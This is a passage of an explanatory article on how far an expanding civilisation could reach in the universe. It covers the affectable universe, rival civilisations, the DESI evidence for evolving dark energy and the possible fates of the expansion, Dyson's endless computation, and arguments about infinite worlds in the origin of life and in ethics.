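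Using the observable universe by mistake would have raised these totals by a factor of 41 or more, depending on the speed of the probes. Limiting ships to 10% of the speed of light would lower them by a factor of at least several hundred. Both changes are small compared with the factor of 10²³ between the biological and digital estimates, so the main uncertainty is whether the inhabitants would be biological or digital.

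### A "universe" level on the Kardashev scale

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by the power available to them. A civilisation at the first level uses all the sunlight that falls on its planet, which for the Earth is 2 × 10¹⁷ watts. A civilisation at the second level uses the whole output of its star, 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and one at the third uses the output of its galaxy, 4 × 10³⁷ watts.

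Many writers have added a fourth level to the Kardashev scale for "the universe". As far as Ord knows, none of these attempts succeeded, because they lacked the right concept of a universe. A civilisation cannot settle all of space, or even all of the observable part. If space is infinite, the power of all its stars is infinite too, so it would be useless as a benchmark for a civilisation's power. Ord proposes the affectable universe as the fourth level, with a power of about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. This is a billion times the power of a galaxy, a step similar in size to those between the lower levels.

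He also adds a level zero of about 10⁸ watts for the first civilisation on Earth, in ancient Mesopotamia. Humanity now controls about 12 trillion watts, slightly more than halfway from level zero to level one on a logarithmic scale.

The affectable universe is a better choice than the observable one, but it is not a natural unit in the way that a star or a galaxy is, because its size depends on the date and the speed of travel. At 10% of the speed of light, the top level falls to about 4 × 10⁴³ watts, and Ord accepts that a "settleable universe" should replace the affectable one if ships turn out to be slow. A civilisation could also never have 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts available at one time. Even at the speed of light, it would take 30 billion years to reach half of the reachable galaxies and 100 billion to reach 99% of them. Many of today's stars would have burnt out by then, and most of the settlements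 could not contact one another.

### Why a finite universe gives the same totals

None of these totals depends on whether the whole universe is finite, because the affectable radius depends on how fast space expands. If dark energy is constant, a civilisation could not reach anything beyond that radius, whether the space there is a few hundred times the volume of the observable universe or infinite.

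A finite universe could change the totals only if it were small enough to wrap around inside the affectable region, because the calculation would then count some galaxies twice. Searches for matched circles rule this out by excluding any repetition within about 45 billion light-years of the Earth.

### Sharing the region with other civilisations

All the estimates so far assume that one civilisation gets the whole region. Bostrom and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, as the absence of other intelligent civilisations from the observable universe, but the observable universe is the wrong region to use. A civilisation that starts to expand today can compete for galaxies within our reach only if it is less than 33 billion light-years away, twice the affectable radius, so one near the edge of the observable universe would not matter. A civilisation that started much earlier could compete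 from further away. Ord calculates that humanity would have to be alone out to 79.4 billion light-years, well beyond the observable universe, to be sure of never meeting anyone. Even if infinite space contains infinitely many civilisations, only those within this distance could affect our share.

A simple model shows how much one rival could take. Suppose that it starts at the same time as us, expands at the same speed, and keeps whatever it reaches first. The border is then a flat surface halfway between the two starting points. If d is the distance between them and R is the maximum distance either can travel, the fraction of our region that we lose is

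(2 + u)(1 − u)² / 4, with u = d/2R

If two civilisations start expanding at the same time and at the speed of light, a rival 16.5 billion light-years away would take about 16% of the affectable universe, and a rival at half that distance would take 32%. A single rival with the same start time and speed can never take more than half, but one that starts earlier or expands faster could take nearly everything.

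If many civilisations expand, each one's share depends on how close together they start. If one arose for every million galaxies, all at about the same time, each would end up with roughly a million galaxies instead of 20 billion. Most would meet their neighbours long before reaching the event horizon, so the horizon would no longer limit them. Olson considers such collisions possible and even quite likely, depending on how far one trusts anthropic arguments, which infer from our own existence how common other civilisations are.

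The main evidence against nearby rivals is that none has arrived. Armstrong and Sandberg ran their calculation backwards to find how many galaxies could have sent probes that would have reached us by now. They found 2.6 million galaxies for launches two billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million for launches five billion years ago at 99%. *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* (2022) makes a similar argument for slower ships. About 500 galaxies like the Milky Way lie within a billion years' travel at 10% of the speed of light, and nobody from any of them seems to have transformed the Earth. The paper concludes that technological civilisations are much rarer than one per galaxy, unless it is physically impossible to rebuild living beings from digital data.

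This inference assumes that at least some civilisations would expand and that we would notice them. Armstrong and Sandberg defend the first assumption by listing varied motives for expanding, such as escaping from a dominant group or stopping others from claiming the galaxies first. They are less confident of the second, because small probes could settle the galaxy without our noticing. Even if both assumptions hold, 388 million galaxies are about 2% of the 20 billion in the affectable universe, so the absence of visitors is weak evidence about civilisations in the rest of the region that started late or far away.

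Telescopes can search much farther, but they show distant galaxies as they were long ago. A civilisation expanding towards us at half the speed of light has already come halfway by the time we can first see it. At 99% of the speed of light, it has covered 99% of the distance, and the time left before it arrives is only about 1% of the time its light took to reach us. Ord explains that a civilisation could remove even this warning by delaying visible activity in each galaxy until light from that galaxy could no longer overtake the frontier. The sky could therefore look empty even if fast-expanding rivals had already claimed some of the galaxies in these totals.

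## What changes if dark energy is not constant

The totals in the previous section depend on an event horizon 16.5 billion light-years away, which exists only if dark energy keeps accelerating the expansion forever. If dark energy fades, the horizon disappears and a signal sent today could eventually reach any galaxy. Since 2024 the DESI galaxy survey has found some evidence, at about 3σ, that dark energy is changing. That evidence concerns the past, but the horizon depends on how dark energy behaves over the entire future.

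### The condition for an event horizon

An event horizon exists only if the integral of c dt/a(t) from now to the infinite future is finite. Three kinds of expansion show that the integral can be finite or infinite.

If distances grow exponentially, as e^(Ht) with t counted from now, the integral is c/H, which is finite. If they grow as t^(2/3), as in a flat universe of pure matter, a signal sent at age t₀ has covered

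3ct₀ [(t/t₀)^(1/3) − 1]

by age t. With t₀ at 13.8 billion years, this is 41 billion light-years when the universe is eight times its present age and 373 billion when it is a thousand times its present age, and it has no upper limit. If distances grow in direct proportion to t, the signal covers ct₀ ln(t/t₀). Each tenfold increase in age then adds only 32 billion light-years, but the distance still has no limit.

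The equation of state, w, connects these cases. It is the ratio of an ingredient's pressure to its energy density, and it determines how fast the ingredient thins out, since density falls as a^(−3(1+w)). Matter has w = 0 and thins out in proportion to volume. Constant dark energy has w = −1 and does not thin out at all. In a flat universe with a single ingredient, the signal covers

(c/H₀) ∫ a^((3w−1)/2) da, from a = 1 to infinity

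The integral is finite only if the exponent is below −1, which requires w < −1/3. The distance is then the Hubble radius times 2/(−1 − 3w), which is one Hubble radius for w = −1, four for w = −0.5 and ten for w = −0.4.

When a universe contains several ingredients, the one that dominates in the long run determines whether there is an event horizon. Temporary acceleration slows a signal's progress but doesn't stop it. The curvature of an open universe thins out as 1/a², like an ingredient with w = −1/3, so an open universe without dark energy eventually grows in proportion to t and has no event horizon.

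### The evidence for evolving dark energy

Cosmologists usually look for changes in dark energy with the formula

w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

where w₀ is the value today and w₀ + wₐ the value in the distant past. Constant dark energy corresponds to w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0.

*DESI DR2 Results II* (2025) combined baryon acoustic oscillation (BAO) distances from DESI's second data release with the CMB and each of three catalogues of type Ia supernovae in turn. Every combination put w₀ above −1 and wₐ below zero. The preference for evolving over constant dark energy was 2.8σ with the Pantheon+ catalogue, 3.8σ with Union3 and 4.2σ with the Dark Energy Survey's supernovae. Without supernovae it was 3.1σ, according to *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026).

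Astronomers have since revised all three catalogues. The Dark Energy Survey recalibrated its brightness measurements and replaced an approximate treatment of dust, which reduced the combined result from 4.2σ to 3.2σ. *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that the limits from the supernovae alone moved by less than 0.2σ. The combined result is more sensitive because it depends on exactly where the values allowed by each kind of data overlap. New estimates of the masses of the supernovae's host galaxies, which correlate with supernova brightness, raised the Pantheon+ figure to 3.2σ and lowered the Union3 figure to 3.4σ. The catalogues now nearly agree, but none gives a result as strong as the 4.2σ reported in 2025.

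| Analysis | Data | w₀ | wₐ | Preference over constant dark energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DESI DR2 Results II* | DESI, CMB | −0.42 | −1.75 | 3.1σ |
| *DESI DR2 Results II* | with original Dark Energy Survey supernovae | −0.75 | −0.86 | 4.2σ |
| Forero-Sánchez and colleagues | DESI almost alone | −0.49 | −1.52 | 1.4σ |
| Adame and colleagues | DESI with new high-redshift data, CMB | −0.54 | −1.39 | 2.7σ |
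| Adame and colleagues | with recalibrated Dark Energy Survey supernovae | −0.82 | −0.65 | 3.2σ |
| Camilleri and colleagues | BAO, CMB, 2,884 supernovae | −0.86 | −0.60 | 3.3σ |
| Abbott and colleagues | all of these kinds, with lensing and clustering | −0.82 | −0.63 | 3.0σ |

Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) report the new high-redshift data in *DESI DR2 Results IV*. They measured the expansion at redshift 2.33, when distances were 30% of their present size, using the light that hydrogen gas absorbs from distant quasars. The result matches the standard model and lies about 2σ from the prediction of the evolving model fitted to the other data. Including it lowered the preference for evolving dark energy, without supernova data, from about 3σ to 2.7σ.

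The result does not depend on any single kind of data. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, left out supernovae, BAO, the CMB, and lensing with galaxy clustering one at a time, and the preference for dynamical dark energy stayed between 2.3σ and 3.2σ. Without supernovae it was 2.6σ.

### Objections to the evidence

If the error estimates are right, a preference of 3.2σ would arise by chance about once in 700 times. The main reason to doubt them is supernova calibration. The review *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) stresses that some combinations with supernovae weaken the evidence considerably, and *Late Time Dynamical Dark Energy and the CMB-Distance Ladder Tension* (2026) finds that even the recalibrated Dark Energy Survey catalogue does not strongly exclude constant dark energy. The strength of the evidence also depends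 on the statistical method. Camilleri and colleagues obtained 3.3σ from the quality of the fit, but a Bayesian comparison, which penalises the two extra parameters, favoured evolving dark energy only weakly.

Giarè and colleagues find that the data determine w best at a redshift of about 0.3, some 3.5 billion years ago, when its value was −0.98 ± 0.02. This is oddly close to −1, the value for constant dark energy, so the evidence for change comes entirely from how w differs before and after that time. If w is held fixed over time, the 2025 DESI data, the CMB and Pantheon+ together give −0.995 ± 0.023, which is almost exactly −1. Chudaykin and colleagues count this among their reasons for calling the results inconclusive.

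The fitted history is also hard to explain physically. In it, w was below −1 in the past, when dark energy would have become denser as space expanded, and is above −1 today. A single ordinary field can't cross −1 without instabilities, so a theory needs something more, such as an interaction between dark energy and dark matter. Simple fields that stay above −1 fit the data hardly better than a constant.

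Alternative explanations have had mixed success. When Giarè and colleagues let the curvature of space vary as well, the preference for evolving dark energy fell from 3.2σ to 2.5σ with the Dark Energy Survey supernovae and from 2.7σ to 1.7σ with Pantheon+, partly because an extra free parameter makes every estimate less certain. The higher optical depth that could explain away the hint of open space would also reconcile DESI with the CMB, but Adame and colleagues object that the matter fraction would then be about 30%, too low to fit the supernova data. *Modified recombination or dynamical dark energy (or both)?* (2026) tested whether the CMB was released differently from the standard account. The preference survived, and the standard account of the release fitted well once dark energy could evolve.

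More data from DESI and the CMB may not settle whether dark energy is constant. *Testing ΛCDM versus dynamical dark energy in one year* (2026) cites a projection that the two together will reach only 3.9σ, even with DESI's extended survey. It proposes using DESI to measure redshifts for supernovae found by the new Rubin Observatory in Chile, to pass 5σ.

### What the fit implies if extended into the future

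In the formula for w(a), the term 1 − a becomes negative after today. If wₐ is negative too, their product is positive and w rises steadily. The density of dark energy relative to today is

a^(−3(1 + w₀ + wₐ)) × e^(3wₐ(a − 1))

and with a negative wₐ the exponential eventually drives it towards zero.

If Adame and colleagues' values from the fit that includes supernovae are right (w₀ = −0.821 and wₐ = −0.65), dark energy's w would pass −1/3 when distances are 1.75 times what they are now. Because matter also slows the expansion, acceleration would end slightly earlier, in about nine billion years. By the time distances had grown fivefold, there would be less dark energy than matter, and from then on a flat universe would expand roughly as t^(2/3). There would be no horizon, so a signal sent today would pass the 16.5 billion light-year limit expected for constant dark energy after about 32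 billion years and keep going.

This calculation is a poor guide to the future. The formula is a straight line in a, which cosmologists chose because it is simple and behaves reasonably in the past. Chudaykin and colleagues describe its parameters as purely effective values that do not fully capture the history of dark energy. Extended into the future, the line rises without limit. With the values above, w exceeds 1 before distances have quadrupled, which is impossible for an ordinary field whose potential energy is not negative. The date also changes with the fit used. In the 2025 fit to DESI and the CMB, w passes −1/3 within a billion years, when distances are only 5% larger than today.

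Other formulas fit the same past and give a different future. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy*, tried five and again found a preference of around 3σ with the recalibrated Dark Energy Survey supernovae. One of the five, named after Barboza and Alcaniz, is

w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a) / (a² + (1 − a)²)

For values of w₀ and wₐ like those above, w rises to about −0.7 after today and then falls back towards w₀. It never reaches −1/3, so the expansion accelerates forever and the horizon remains. We cannot tell from observations of the past which of these two futures will occur.

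Even if the evidence for change goes away, dark energy could still decay later. A perfect measurement of w = −1 up to today would make a lasting horizon the simplest expectation, but would not guarantee one.

### Possible fates of the expansion

| Future | What it requires | How far a signal sent now could go |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting horizon | w stays at −1, or between −1 and −1/3 | A finite distance |
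| Big Rip | w stays below −1 | A finite distance, in a finite time |
| Recollapse | Dark energy becomes negative, or it fades and space is closed | Limited by the time left, and by the size of space if it is finite |
| Unlimited expansion without a horizon | Dark energy fades and space is flat or open | Any distance |

In a Big Rip, dark energy becomes denser as space expands, and distances become infinite within a finite time. If dark energy were the only ingredient, the time left would be 2/(3|1 + w|H₀), or about 96 billion years for w = −1.1. Ord explains that the expansion would pull apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms, so a civilisation would have a deadline and could not be as patient as slow losses at the horizon would otherwise allow. Current fits point away from a Big Rip, because in them w was below −1 in the past and has been rising.

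The universe can recollapse only if its expansion stops, which means that H², the square of the expansion rate, must fall to zero. Matter and positive dark energy both add to H², so it can reach zero only if something else contributes a negative amount. Dark energy that fades without becoming negative still adds to H². A negative cosmological constant would eventually stop the expansion, whatever the curvature of space, because its density stays constant while everything else thins out.

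A field with positive energy could outweigh such a constant for now, which would allow the acceleration seen today. As the field's energy fell, the total would turn negative and space would start to contract. In 2025 the physicists Hoang Nhan Luu, Yu-Cheng Qiu and Henry Tye fitted such a model to data from DESI and the Dark Energy Survey. In their best fit, the universe lasts 33 billion years in total, which would leave about 20 billion. Their estimate assumes one particular kind of field, and the data allow a wide range of values for its properties. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) calls a Big Crunch a "remote possibility".

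### When the size of space limits resources

Once the horizon is gone, the extent of the whole universe, which makes no difference under constant dark energy, limits a civilisation's resources.

The example used earlier, a three-sphere with Ωk = −0.0031, has about 800 times the volume of the observable universe. If dark energy fades to nothing in such a universe, curvature eventually halts the expansion, because it thins out more slowly than matter. The expansion stops when distances are about 100 times what they are now, and the universe ends in a crunch some 80 trillion years after the Big Bang. Light can travel almost exactly once round a closed universe of matter between its beginning and its end, so a signal sent now, early in that history, would have time to reach even the opposite point of the sphere. A civilisation could in principle reach all the matter in the sphere, about 18,000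 times what lies inside the present event horizon, but would have to use it before the crunch.

A flat three-torus has a finite amount of matter too, but it would expand forever. Without the horizon, a signal could circle the torus any number of times. If space is infinite and either flat or open, the amount of matter within reach grows without limit. Fits that allow dark energy to evolve give a curvature within 1σ of zero, so they do not show which of these cases would apply.

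### Dyson's scheme for endless computation

Unlimited reach is not the only way to avoid a limit on computation. In 1979 Freeman Dyson proposed that a civilisation could think forever on a finite store of energy if it kept getting colder, since erasures are cheaper in the cold. If a civilisation spends one joule on its first period of thought, then halves its temperature and repeats the same amount of thought for half a joule, and so on, the total cost is

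1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 joules

for an endless series of periods. Each lasts longer than the one before, because colder creatures think more slowly, but that makes no difference to them.

Waste heat complicates the plan. Dyson assumed that a creature at temperature T thinks at a rate proportional to T and uses power in proportion to T². He calculated that the most heat it can radiate falls faster, as T³, so a cold creature would overheat if it were always awake. His remedy was hibernation. The creature stays awake for a fraction of the time proportional to T and radiates throughout. If T falls as t^(−α), the total amount of thought and the total energy are proportional to

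∫ t^(−2α) dt and ∫ t^(−3α) dt

The first integral grows without limit if α is at most 1/2, and the second is finite if α is greater than 1/3. Any α above 1/3 and up to 1/2 therefore allows endless thought on a finite amount of energy. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

The scheme requires surroundings that keep cooling. Krauss and Starkman showed in *Life, the Universe, and Nothing* (2000) that constant dark energy prevents this, because radiation from the event horizon sets a minimum temperature. A finite store of energy then allows only a finite number of bit erasures. Ord adds that some plans for endless survival need structures that grow without limit, but the horizon limits how large a structure can be and still hold together.

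Dyson's scheme for surviving indefinitely fails more because of the fixed minimum temperature than because of the horizon itself. If w settles between −1 and −1/3, an event horizon still exists, but H falls in proportion to 1/t. The horizon's temperature falls with H, faster than Dyson's creatures need to cool, and the horizon's proper radius grows without limit. Katherine Freese and William Kinney argued in 2002 that life might persist indefinitely in some universes of this kind, even though their expansion accelerates forever.

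Without any horizon, the background in a flat universe of matter cools as t^(−2/3), which is also fast enough. Krauss and Starkman also raised an objection that does not depend on dark energy. A system with a fixed amount of matter and a fixed size has a smallest gap between its quantum energy levels, and once it is much colder than that gap, it can no longer compute in Dyson's way. It also has a limited number of memory states, so its thoughts must eventually repeat. Dyson replied that this is fatal to digital life, but that analogue life might escape it by spreading over an ever larger volume, which narrows the gaps. Nobody knows whether anything could think in that form.

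### Decaying matter and other civilisations

Ord gives two reasons to doubt that a civilisation would get infinite resources even if it could travel without limit. First, physicists widely suspect that most matter eventually decays. If it does, a civilisation that reached distant galaxies late would find only scattered electrons, positrons and faint light. Second, collecting these might take more energy than they contain.

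Even so, the finite amount could be enormous. No experiment has detected proton decay, which puts the proton's lifetime above roughly 10³⁴ years. In an infinite flat universe containing only matter, a signal sent today could in 10³⁴ years reach across a region about 5 × 10²³ times the volume of the observable universe.

Other civilisations might impose a much lower limit. If a civilisation has any chance of arising on a given planet, an infinite universe that resembles ours everywhere would contain infinitely many of them. Without a horizon to keep them apart, each would eventually meet neighbours on every side and be left with a finite share. In mathematics, an infinite supply can be divided so that infinitely many parties each receive an infinite amount, for instance by numbering the galaxies and giving each party its own endless sequence. But the parties would have to agree on a starting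 point, and space has no natural centre. Ord doubts that they could arrange this with signals of finite speed.

Neither problem would directly rule out Dyson's scheme, which needs only a finite store of energy. A civilisation surrounded by neighbours would still have a region of empty space that grew as the universe expanded, and all parts of that region could stay in contact with each other. Ord concludes that if w ends up above −1/3, endless computation may just be possible.

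## When the unreachable part of the universe matters to an argument

A civilisation gains nothing from galaxies it can never reach, so estimates of its resources leave them out. Other arguments depend only on those galaxies existing. Scientists have used them to explain how life could have begun by a very unlikely accident. Philosophers have worried that infinitely many inhabited worlds would make what anyone does on this one morally irrelevant.

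### Accidents too rare for the observable universe

Many biologists think life began with RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA that can both store information and speed up chemical reactions. To copy itself, an RNA chain probably needs at least 40 to 100 links, called nucleotides. Experiments on how such chains could have formed without life have reliably produced chains of only about ten nucleotides. In *Emergence of life in an inflationary universe*, Totani (2019) calculates how many stars it would take for a long enough chain to form somewhere by chance, if nucleotides join one at a time.

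Long chains are rare for two reasons. Each further link requires another reaction before the supply of active nucleotides runs out, so chains of l links occur with a frequency of about 1/l!, where l! is the product of all the whole numbers up to l. There are also four kinds of nucleotide, so only one chain in 4^l has a particular sequence. The number of stars needed for one success is therefore roughly

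N = (l! × 4^l) / C

where C is the number of chances per star. Totani puts C at about 5 × 10³². He assumes one habitable planet for every ten stars, 10²⁵ available nucleotides on each, and one round of chemistry a year for 500 million years. The number of nucleotides could be wrong by many powers of ten, but l! grows so fast that this makes little difference to the length of chain one can expect.

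For a chain of 40 links, N is about 10³⁹. The observable universe has around 10²² stars, so the chance that such a chain formed anywhere in it is about one in 10¹⁷. The longest chain we would expect there has 32 links.

Totani proposes that the whole universe is probably much larger than the part we can observe. If inflation lasted twice as long as the sixty e-folds needed to explain what we see, it produced a region with 10⁷⁸ times the volume of the observable universe and about 10¹⁰⁰ stars, enough for a 66-link chain. He thinks it would be an odd coincidence if inflation had stopped almost exactly at the minimum. Thirteen e-folds more than the minimum would produce the 10³⁹ stars needed for a 40-link chain, so the argument does not require infinite space.

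Koonin (2007), in *The cosmological model of eternal inflation and the transition from chance*, had earlier argued that in an infinite universe, a whole system for copying genes and building proteins could have arisen by chance. With infinitely many planets, any accident that physics allows will happen somewhere, however unlikely. Totani prefers a finite region because it gives a definite relation between the size of the universe and the length of the chain.

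Life could be that rare and still have arisen here, because observers can only find themselves on planets where life started, even if that happens around only one star in 10³⁹. Life's early appearance on Earth seems to be better evidence than our existence that life starts easily. Totani answers that an event equally likely at any time in the Earth's history would have about a one in ten chance of happening as early as life did. Intelligent observers may also need life to start early, because the brightening Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years.

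This shows that a very improbable origin of life is compatible with what we observe, but not that life began that way, since a large enough universe can accommodate almost any improbable origin. Totani also finds that slightly more favourable chemistry would remove the need for a larger universe. If a fifth of the chains survived from one round to the next and could keep growing over five rounds, the observable universe alone could produce a chain of 42 links. His account makes the testable prediction that astronomers will find no life that originated separately from ours. Finding such life would imply that some process assembles chains much faster than random addition.

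Planets we can never reach can help explain why we exist, because the more planets there are, the more likely it is that life starts on at least one of them. If life starts independently around only one in 10³⁹ stars, the next origin would be about 20 quadrillion light-years away, more than a million times the distance to the cosmic event horizon. But a civilisation searching for a rare molecule by trial and error can count only the trials whose results could reach it.

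### Exact copies of the Earth

In *Many worlds in one* (2001), Garriga and Vilenkin argue that if space is infinite, infinitely many regions the size of the observable universe have had exactly the same history as ours, from the release of the cosmic microwave background to the present. In classical physics, such a region has infinitely many possible histories, because a particle's position can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. But in quantum mechanics, histories that differ too slightly interfere and do not count as separate alternatives.

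We can then describe a history with a finite list by dividing the region into small cells of space and time and recording which of a limited number of ranges each physical quantity falls in for each cell. Even Planck-scale cells would number only about 10²⁴⁴, so there are at most roughly e^(10²⁴⁴) histories. If inflation produces infinitely many regions that develop independently, every history with a probability above zero will almost certainly occur infinitely often. Garriga and Vilenkin call the argument "far from being a rigorous proof" but consider the conclusion plausible.

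Tegmark (2003), in *Parallel Universes*, estimates how far away the copies are. He calculates that about 10¹¹⁵ protons could fit into the observable universe at temperatures below 100 million degrees. If each of those places is either full or empty, there are 2 to the power 10¹¹⁵ possible arrangements, so finding a match would mean searching about that many regions. The distance grows with the cube root of the number of regions, but a cube root only divides the exponent by three, which hardly changes a number this large. Tegmark therefore puts the nearest region identical to ours about 10 to the power 10¹¹⁵ metres away. He crudely estimates that the nearest copy of a particular person is 10 to the power 10²⁹ metres away, but thinks the true distance is probably much smaller, because the processes that form planets and drive evolution operate everywhere.

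The estimate assumes that space is infinite and that matter is "ergodic", meaning that sampling many regions of one universe gives the same range of outcomes as restarting a single region many times. Tegmark calls this picture fairly uncontroversial and notes that it fits the data. A large finite universe also fits the data, as the measurements of curvature and the searches for repeated patterns show. But ordinary inflation does not create nearly enough space for copies. Totani's 10⁷⁸ observable universes would extend only about 10⁵³ metres. Reaching 10 to the power 10²⁹ metres would take more than 10²⁹ e-folds, so exact copies require either eternal inflation or a universe that is infinite for some other reason.

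Soler Gil and Alfonseca (2013), in *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space*, reject the whole idea. They begin with the version published in 1979 by G. B. Brundrit and George Ellis, who is now a leading critic of physical infinities. It used classical physics, in which the possible histories form a larger infinity than the planets do, so each planet could have a different history. This is a good objection to exact repetition, but Garriga and Vilenkin avoid it by using quantum mechanics to make the number of histories finite.

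Soler Gil and Alfonseca also argue that even approximate repetition has zero probability, because the histories close to ours fill a finite part of an infinite range of possibilities. This follows only if all possibilities are equally likely. A bell curve also extends to infinity, yet a finite range near its peak has a positive probability. The early universe was nearly uniform, with small random variations, so the probabilities of its possible states are closer to a bell curve than to an even spread.

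They object that Garriga and Vilenkin's argument depends on a disputed interpretation of quantum mechanics and sets aside black holes and the Big Bang, where energy densities may have no limit. They add that the number of possible histories might keep growing in an expanding universe, but this objection is weak because the argument concerns histories up to a fixed date. The argument does have a gap around black holes. Garriga and Vilenkin respond by treating histories that differ only at such extreme densities as the same, and by appealing to the area bound, which would limit the number of states without requiring that choice.

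In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* (2006), Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin ask whether the existence of exact copies of people should change how we feel about our decisions. They imagine a novelist choosing between writing and watching television. Whatever he does, infinitely many people exactly like him will write and infinitely many will not. They conclude that this should not bother someone who cares about finishing his own book, or a father who wants to comfort his own daughter. It does undermine a wish to protect something because it is the only one of its kind, and it creates a problem for anyone who wants to increase the total happiness in the universe.

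### When a total is already infinite

Nick Bostrom works out that problem in detail in *Infinite Ethics* (2011). He considers theories that add up the value of all lives or experiences in the world and judge an action by its effect on the total. In a finite world, the size of the rest of the world doesn't change that effect. Even if a hundred thousand other planets had suffered atrocities like ours, preventing one here would still spare millions of people.

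This reasoning fails in an infinite world. Suppose that infinitely many lives each contain at least some fixed amount of good, and infinitely many others each contain at least some fixed amount of bad. The total good and the total bad are then both infinite. Adding a finite amount to either leaves it the same size, and subtracting one from the other gives no defined answer. Neither saving a million people nor killing them would therefore change the total. Bostrom calls this "infinitarian paralysis" and regards it as a reason to reject any theory that implies it.

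Taking an average does not solve the problem, because a finite change divided among infinitely many people is zero. Someone who thinks the universe is probably finite still faces the problem if they aim to maximise the expected total. They must multiply each possible total by its probability, and an infinite total multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite.

### Why only the affectable part may count

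Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that ethics is about choices, and a choice can affect only a finite part of the universe. Whatever happens beyond the event horizon will be the same whichever option we choose. The difference in value between two options is therefore finite, even if the total value is infinite.

They begin with economic growth. At 2% a year, the world economy would be 10⁸⁶⁰ times its present size in 100,000 years, since 1.02 to the power 100,000 is about 10⁸⁶⁰. Nothing slower than light could have gone further than the Milky Way and its immediate surroundings by then. Sandberg and Manheim calculate what the galaxy's matter, about 3 × 10⁴² kilograms, could be worth:

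| Use of the Milky Way's matter | Total value (dollars) | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Turn it into plutonium at the current price | 1.5 × 10⁴⁹ | 0.075% |
| Turn it into people who each produce $1 million a year | 4 × 10⁵¹ | 0.08% |
| Turn it into people who each produce $10¹⁰⁰ a year | about 4 × 10¹⁴⁵ | 0.3% |

They compare these totals with the present value of all human production, which they put at $50 quadrillion. The correct value for an income of $100 trillion a year discounted at 2% is $5 quadrillion, but this correction changes the growth rates by only a few thousandths of a percentage point. To keep up 2% growth, each of the 4 × 10⁴⁰ people that the galaxy's matter could make would eventually have to produce about 10⁸³³ dollars' worth of goods a year.

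The example shows that growth at today's rates must end unless the value of what each person can produce has no practical limit. Over longer periods, the matter within reach increases at most as the cube of time, so any steady percentage growth eventually overtakes it.

To cover value of every kind, Sandberg and Manheim argue from limits on information. A finite region with finite energy has a finite number of possible states. They assume that value depends either on the physical state of the world or on the judgements of physical brains. A ranking of all the possible states then has only finitely many steps between the worst and the best. They multiply a limit per cubic centimetre by the galaxy's volume to calculate that the Milky Way could hold at most 10¹³⁴ bits. The area bound gives a much lower limit, about 4 × 10¹¹¹ bits for a sphere 100,000 light-years across. The difference doesn't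 affect the argument, which requires only that the number be finite.

The limit on information does not by itself rule out enormous values, since a computer can store the number 10⁸⁶⁰ in fewer than 3,000 bits. The finite number of states guarantees only that some upper limit exists, so the growth example needs its separate assumption about what people can produce.

Some people hold that one good can be infinitely better than another, so that, for example, no number of bananas could make up for a human life. Sandberg and Manheim answer that in a finite world finite numbers can express the same preference. Suppose there can be at most M of each of three goods, and that any amount of A outranks any amount of B, which in turn outranks any amount of C. They give each C a value of 1, each B a value of M + 1, and each A a value of M² + 1. The value for A is slightly too low, because M of B and M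 of C together are worth M² + 2M, but raising it to (M + 1)² fixes this. These values are huge but finite, and lead to the same choices as the supposedly infinite preference.

Their figure for the size of the reachable region is also wrong. They put the event horizon 14.5 billion light-years away, but the integral they give for it is correct and yields 16.5 billion. They may have confused the horizon with the Hubble radius, which is 14.4 billion light-years. The error makes the region's volume about a third too small, which would matter in an estimate of resources but not in an argument that only needs the region to be finite.

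### If physics allows infinite effects

Bostrom considered this reply, which he called the "causal approach", before Sandberg and Manheim made it. One of his objections is that it separates doing good from improving the world. Under this approach, we should help someone even though, by the ordinary rules of addition, the world's total value is no higher afterwards. Sandberg and Manheim accept this because they think a moral decision should depend on the difference it makes.

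His other objection is more serious. According to our best theories, we can affect only a finite region, but nobody should be completely certain that those theories are right. If there is any positive probability that our actions could benefit or harm infinitely many people, their expected effect is infinite or undefined, and the paralysis returns. A rule to ignore everything outside our future light cone would not help, because if faster-than-light influence turned out to be possible, its effects on people would clearly matter. Bostrom adds that in some cosmological models, such as an infinite universe that goes through endless cycles, even influences slower than light could reach infinitely many people.

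The event horizon may not last, because dark energy may fade. Sandberg and Manheim wrote that there was no evidence on whether dark energy changes, but the DESI results have since provided some. Even without a horizon, Sandberg and Manheim would expect a finite total because, like Ord, they expect matter to decay.

They concede they cannot refute the objection from uncertainty, but give several reasons to resist it. New theories in physics have more often tightened limits than removed them. Relativity, for example, allows fewer kinds of motion than Newton's mechanics. This is a reason to assign infinite effects a low probability, but not a probability of zero.

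Sandberg and Manheim also question whether a rational person must maximise expected value here. Two common defences of the rule are that wins and losses even out over many similar bets, and that traders can profit from anyone who breaks it. Neither applies to a one-off question about which laws of physics are true. They also mention a proposal to treat moral theories like parties in a parliament that have to bargain, so that a theory involving infinite value could not determine the result by itself. These suggestions are reasonable, but they change the rule for making decisions, so solving the problem then requires a disputed theory of choice as well as a finite affectable universe.

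Giving infinite possibilities absolute priority is hard to accept too. Bostrom describes a rule under which an action that raised the chance of an infinite good by a hundred-trillionth of a per cent would be right even if it was certain to destroy a million species like ours. He calls this the fanaticism problem. He argues that we can't rely on an action's far-fetched chances of producing infinite good and infinite harm to offset each other, because they would have to cancel exactly, and guesses and hunches about such remote possibilities are very unlikely to do so.

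### Comparing one infinite world with another

Philosophers who want to judge whole worlds, including the parts nobody can affect, need a better method than comparing totals. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, start from a rule that almost all proposals accept. Match each person or place in one world with the same person or place in the other, subtract the values, and add up the differences:

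| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
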